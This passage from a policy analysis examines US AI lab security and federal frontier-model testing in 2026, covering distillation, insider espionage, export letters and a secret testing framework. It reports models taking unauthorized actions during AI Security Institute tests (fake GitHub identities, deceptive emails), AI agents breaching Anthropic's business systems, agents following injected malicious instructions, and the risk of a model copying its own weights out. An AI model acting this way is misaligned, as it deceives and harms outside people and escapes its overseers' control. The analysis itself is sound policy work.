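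The method can require very little data. In one experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an existing Alibaba model further. An American company might notice billions of tokens going to a few customers, but would have great difficulty recognizing 5,000 useful answers among its normal traffic.

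The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped China catch up. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory supports the official's view but does not prove it. The agencies inferred that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies valued the data, but they do not measure how much it improved their models. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without answers from American models. Reuters' documents show how widely Chinese developers use distillation, but they do not measure how much it contributes either.

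Distillation is better suited to catching up with leading models than to taking the lead. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### Why guarding the weights does not prevent distillation

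A distiller queries a developer's model as a customer and trains its own model to give similar answers. It does not need access to the weights, which stay encrypted in the developer's data center. Confidential computing, vetted staff and an isolated building would not stop distillation, because the distiller collects only the answers that the developer sells to customers.

Limits on how fast data can leave a site would not help much either. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte weights file would take months to transfer, but a billion tokens of text, about four gigabytes at roughly four bytes each, would take nine hours. A developer could not slow the answers further without giving its paying customers worse service.

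Neither SL5 nor the data center standards that Anthropic and others requested would therefore prevent distillation. Developers can defend against it by checking who is using the model, limiting accounts and sharing records of suspicious behavior. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which the agencies said distillers were trying to extract. Protecting the weights is still worthwhile, because a thief who copies them gets the whole model, including abilities that a distiller's queries might miss.

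### An engineer's files, a recording device and a startup's agents

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard it can be to stop an insider. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account while making plans with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect and manage them, but did not include model weights. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department.

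Ding's case is a useful test of the proposals, although he took the files long before the plan, so it does not show that the government failed to keep its promise. Confidential computing would not have protected documents that Ding was allowed to read, and a slow connection would hardly have delayed 2,000 pages. The background check for a security clearance might have missed him at hiring, because he developed his plans in China after joining Google. Continued screening with government help would have had a better chance of catching him. The Institute for Progress had proposed federal help with screening personnel, but the plan did not specifically include it. A two-way channel with the FBI might also have helped, but only if Google or the bureau had noticed something to share.

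The conviction may deter other employees, especially those who intend to stay in the United States, but it could not take back anything anyone had already learned from the files.

A more recent case is still unresolved. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on October 9, 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

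If the accusation is true, the device targeted executives' conversations, which most of the proposals did not protect. Executives discuss plans, research results and people, so a recording could reveal an algorithmic insight without any data leaving a computer. Standards for training clusters would not have applied to the room. Classified warnings would have helped only if an intelligence agency already had information about the engineer. The most relevant measures would be regular searches for listening devices, rules on what staff may bring into sensitive meetings, and continued screening. A lab can adopt the first two without federal help.

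eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) described the third case. Researchers at Cathedral, an AI security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

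The companies' accounts can both be right about the facts, and they differ mainly on how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. The agents did not have to reach the weights to get information a spy would want, since salary records and private messages can help a foreign service decide which employees to approach and what to offer them.

Of the March 2025 proposals, ARI's call for regular penetration tests by intelligence agencies would probably have helped most here. Such a test could have uncovered the weak supplier under rules everyone had agreed on beforehand. Standards for model weights would not have covered payroll software, and an intelligence agency could not have warned Anthropic of a foreign plot because there was none. The case also shows that a lab can pay for much of this work itself by hiring outside testers and checking its suppliers.

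Better-defended data centers would probably have changed little in any of these cases. But the cases do not show that such defenses are unnecessary, because the public hears mainly about detected thefts. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the public might never find out. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported that FBI officials had warned that China and other states were targeting American AI companies. It added that OpenAI had disclosed breaches of its internal systems by people looking for details of its models' design.

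### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The plan left out the proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, but several groups still argue for it. ARI wants the president to designate the whole industry, including frontier developers, model weights, data centers, chipmakers and the services that deliver AI to customers. The American Security Project wants a narrower designation for AI data centers. It also wants federal baselines for their physical and cyber security, and more money and staff for CISA.

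Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often free of charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists help after an attack, security software and real-time threat intelligence suited to the company. ARI's version would also bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The American Security Project argued that the authorities rarely learn of data center intrusions because nobody has to report them. It also noted that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers, although sites that host federal systems must meet separate requirements.

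ARI based its case on four tests that CISA had proposed for new sectors. They ask whether the industry forms a coherent group, whether disrupting it would cause severe harm, whether existing rules are inadequate and whether coordination would help. The severe harm test is easier to meet than it was in 2025. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project called this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI.

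This argument is stronger for sabotage than for theft. US law defines critical infrastructure by the damage that its "incapacity or destruction" would do. A data center that loses power is incapacitated, but a developer can keep serving its customers after a spy copies its weights. Designation as critical infrastructure could still bring labs useful intelligence about spies.

One objection is that other industries have made similar requests. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, mentioned space and cloud computing to Johnson. He expected frontier models to be covered eventually, but thought they might fall under an existing sector such as information technology. The Biden administration considered designating space and the bioeconomy as sectors but added neither in 2024. ARI reported that officials thought space was too involved in "many different sectors" to make sense as a separate one, and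 that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough.

ARI replied that AI has distinctive risks, such as stolen weights and poisoned training data, and no existing regulator able to handle them. That distinguishes AI fairly well from the bioeconomy, but less convincingly from space, because ARI itself emphasized how deeply AI is embedded in government, finance, energy and other sectors. Officials could cite this as a reason to let each sector manage its own AI. The argument is stronger if applied only to frontier developers, since none of those sectors is responsible for guarding a model before its release.

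Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. ARI chose CISA because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates with the rest of the government. But the Commerce and Treasury Departments have recently been more prominent in AI security, and CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, so it is doubtful for now that CISA would lead. If agencies spent a year arguing over this, labs might get help later than they would through informal cooperation.

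The two designations would also apply differently to the cases above. The American Security Project's designation would cover the buildings where companies keep weights, but probably not a lab's conference room or payroll system. ARI's could cover the whole company, but it would also include so many other businesses that the lead agency would have to choose where to use its limited staff. ARI therefore proposed that CISA and NIST rank the businesses by risk.

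### Working with the national laboratories

Some AI companies already work closely with the government through the Energy Department's national laboratories, which include the sites that design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry. Before the 2015 information-sharing law lapsed, CSIS examined how such partnerships affect security.

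CSIS argued that they could make theft riskier. Nuclear weapons systems run on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research does not. A foreign service that broke in to steal an AI company's secrets might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, and the United States could respond much more severely than it would to commercial espionage. Fear of that response might deter some attacks, but an ordinary theft might also become a dangerous crisis if the United States misread the intruder's purpose.

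The deterrent is speculative because it depends on the victim identifying the attacker, which CSIS acknowledged is often difficult. It also protects only what is near the nuclear work. A spy who wanted OpenAI's weights could still target OpenAI itself or one of its cloud providers, where an intrusion would look like commercial espionage.

Partnerships also create new targets. The administration planned an American Science Cloud to share scientific data among government, companies and universities. Each organization that joins gives attackers another possible way in, and some have weaker defenses than a nuclear laboratory. CSIS pointed to Silk Typhoon, a China-linked hacking group that had used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data.

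To limit these risks, CSIS recommended requiring strict approval and identity checks for everyone who joins the science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the national laboratories. It also wanted Congress to renew the 2015 law and the government to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. The data restrictions look the most practical, because the Energy Department can write them into its own partnership agreements.

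## CAISI and federal testing of frontier models after the plan

By December 2026, federal agencies had done little to help AI companies protect their models from spies, but they had become much more involved in testing what the models could do. The AI Action Plan had put CAISI, the testing center at NIST, in charge of this testing. In June 2026, President Trump gave a central part of the testing to the NSA, and his administration restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing also affects lab security because it gives more people access to models that spies would like to steal.

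### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first voluntary testing agreements, which gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions. Few of the plan's other security recommendations have led to such concrete action.

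CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic had asked for both in March 2025.

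NIST gave the number of evaluations but not their results. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. This finding does not show how well a developer guards its weights.

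CAISI has contributed most clearly to developers' own security through SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centers, which a CAISI employee co-wrote. The agreements also cover research to "advance the state of AI security", which could include protecting model weights, though NIST did not specify this.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On May 20, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft in which the administration wanted AI labs to share their models at least 90 days before public release. The final order reduced this to "up to 30 days".

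The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. NIST's director is only consulted, through the Commerce Secretary, and the order does not mention CAISI. OpenAI had wanted a single "front door" to the national security agencies, but a developer may now have to deal with several of them.

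The same agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development qualified as a covered frontier model. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. These partners would get the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before this early release to partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release.

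In this order, President Trump addressed theft more directly than the White House had in the plan's recommendations, making it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". But the order does not require developers to secure their weights or direct any agency to help them do so. Its detailed instructions on defense cover the networks of government agencies and organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

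The order makes the government's access to models that developers share with it subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Covering insider risk is sensible because a government employee could leak a model as easily as a lab employee could. However, the order does not define "appropriate", identify the attackers an agency must be able to stop, or make anyone responsible if a model leaks. The requirements also apply only to the government's access, and the clause on trusted partners contains no security terms.

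### The export letter to Anthropic

The order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports to impose a license requirement.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic disabled access to both models the same day.

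Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, but there is little doubt that it existed. Reuters saw a copy, and Rep. Liccardo questioned the decision in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later acknowledged at a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, but argued that the law did not require them to.

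Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. In the letter granting this permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards", but he did not explain what they were. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ending the episode after 18 days.

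The June letter went further than the export restrictions on some model weights that Anthropic had asked for in March 2025. A restriction on weights alone lets foreign customers keep using a model over the internet while the weights stay in an American data center. The letter also restricted use of the models, including by people inside Anthropic. It was a private order to one company, sent shortly after Anthropic had released the models, rather than the general policy Anthropic had proposed.

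The letter could have made distillation harder for foreign customers and stopped a foreign intelligence service from using a foreign employee's legitimate access, but like other export controls, it would not have stopped a thief. It was also a crude protection against insiders, because it shut out every foreign employee, including those who posed no threat, and did nothing about Americans whom a foreign service might recruit.

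### The unpublished framework

An official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House reviewed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia the next day but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies remained "in the dark" about the contents. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who heard about it at or after the meetings, so some details may be wrong or incomplete.

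According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

The framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need. CAISI can still download and test open models without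 permission, so the omission matters more to American developers of open models, some of whom told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Some of the reported terms concern security. During the review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's staff, although it could also mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would address a real weakness, because labs often use a new model internally before outsiders have tested it, and a spy might recruit any engineer with access. In that case, a lab would also lose some use of its best model for up to a month, which gives it a reason not to volunteer.

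Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records about the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* lists the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices as defendants. Hale (2026) reported the case on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and the framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since then.

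### Outside auditors under a separate accord

In September 2026 the White House also reached a public agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation.

The agreement originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

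In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked for outside audits of labs' security. The external auditors now planned will instead monitor "model safety". The internal controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls could help stop a model from copying its own weights out of a lab, a danger METR had raised, but would not necessarily stop an employee from doing so. An auditor could examine both risks, but the published commitments do not require it.

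### Is the testing really voluntary?

To justify the executive order, the administration argues that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates security problems that agencies must handle together. It says they can do so without "overly burdensome regulation". Early access gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else can use the same model to look for them. Agencies could also start without waiting for Congress.

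The NSA's tests have good reason to be secret, because a detailed test of hacking ability might teach attackers something, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker, because the White House could publish the framework's definitions, deadlines and rules for storing models without revealing any test questions. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it doesn't require the framework to be secret.

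Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. His main evidence is that in June, after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to open it to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks companies now understand that they could lose access to their customers if they refuse a request.

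Conner also worries that officials could play favorites, secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model or approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, he added that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

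People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favors free markets, gave a similar account in August and predicted that the result would be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

The order's promise not to create a license does not resolve this objection, because it limits only what the order itself authorizes and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers untouched. But both of Conner's cases happened before the framework was finished, so they show that the administration was willing to restrict a release, not that it would punish a company for declining a review under the framework. That distinction may do little to reassure a company deciding whether to submit a model.

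Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power by law, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead oversight and told Nolan that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

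The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the NSA's power, since the order also involves the Treasury and CISA in developing the standard. But the NSA's director alone decides which models meet the standard, and because the process is classified, a developer has little basis for disputing the decision.

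The federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently before agencies make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would take time and give more people access to unreleased models. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Security requirements in those criteria would fill the gap the order left.

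### Warning and exposure

A test gives the most useful warning if it takes place before anyone could have stolen the model. Under the August framework, companies submit models shortly before release, when a lab may already have used its model internally for weeks with the weights on its own servers. The test can still help banks and hospitals prepare for the public release, but it may come too late for the lab to learn that it should have been guarding the model more closely.

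Earlier tests would give more warning, but they would also give agencies access to the model for longer. The added risk of theft depends mainly on where the testing happens.

| Where testers use the model | Advantage | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's online service | The weights stay where they are | A stolen login could give an outsider access |
| On the developer's secured computers | Testers can examine the model more closely | More people enter a sensitive site |
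| On government computers with a copy of the weights | The developer can't see classified questions | A thief has a second place to steal the weights |

The order refers only to "access", which could mean any of these. NIST mentions classified testing in CAISI's agreements but doesn't say whether developers hand over their weights for it.

If most labs are at about SL3, a classified government network may be harder to break into than the lab itself, so keeping a second copy of the weights there would not necessarily double the risk. But government agencies lose secrets too. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The standards that the plan called for in high-security government data centers still have no public version, so outsiders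 cannot judge how well an agency would protect a lab's weights.

Removing a model's safeguards for testing makes the theft of a tester's login much more dangerous, because the thief can immediately use a model that does not refuse dangerous requests. It makes little difference if the weights are stolen, because a thief who has them can usually remove the safeguards through further training.

A model can also cause harm during a test without anyone stealing it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, Nolan reported. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which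 would also make it harder to steal a model.

Early access is probably worth the added exposure if agencies test on the developer's computers whenever they can and copy the weights only for classified work that requires it. The logs and access limits reported in the August framework are sensible precautions either way. A voluntary program should also give labs some bargaining power, because a company can refuse to hand over its weights until an agency shows it can protect them at least as well as the company does. If Conner is right that companies no longer feel free to refuse, they have lost much of that power.
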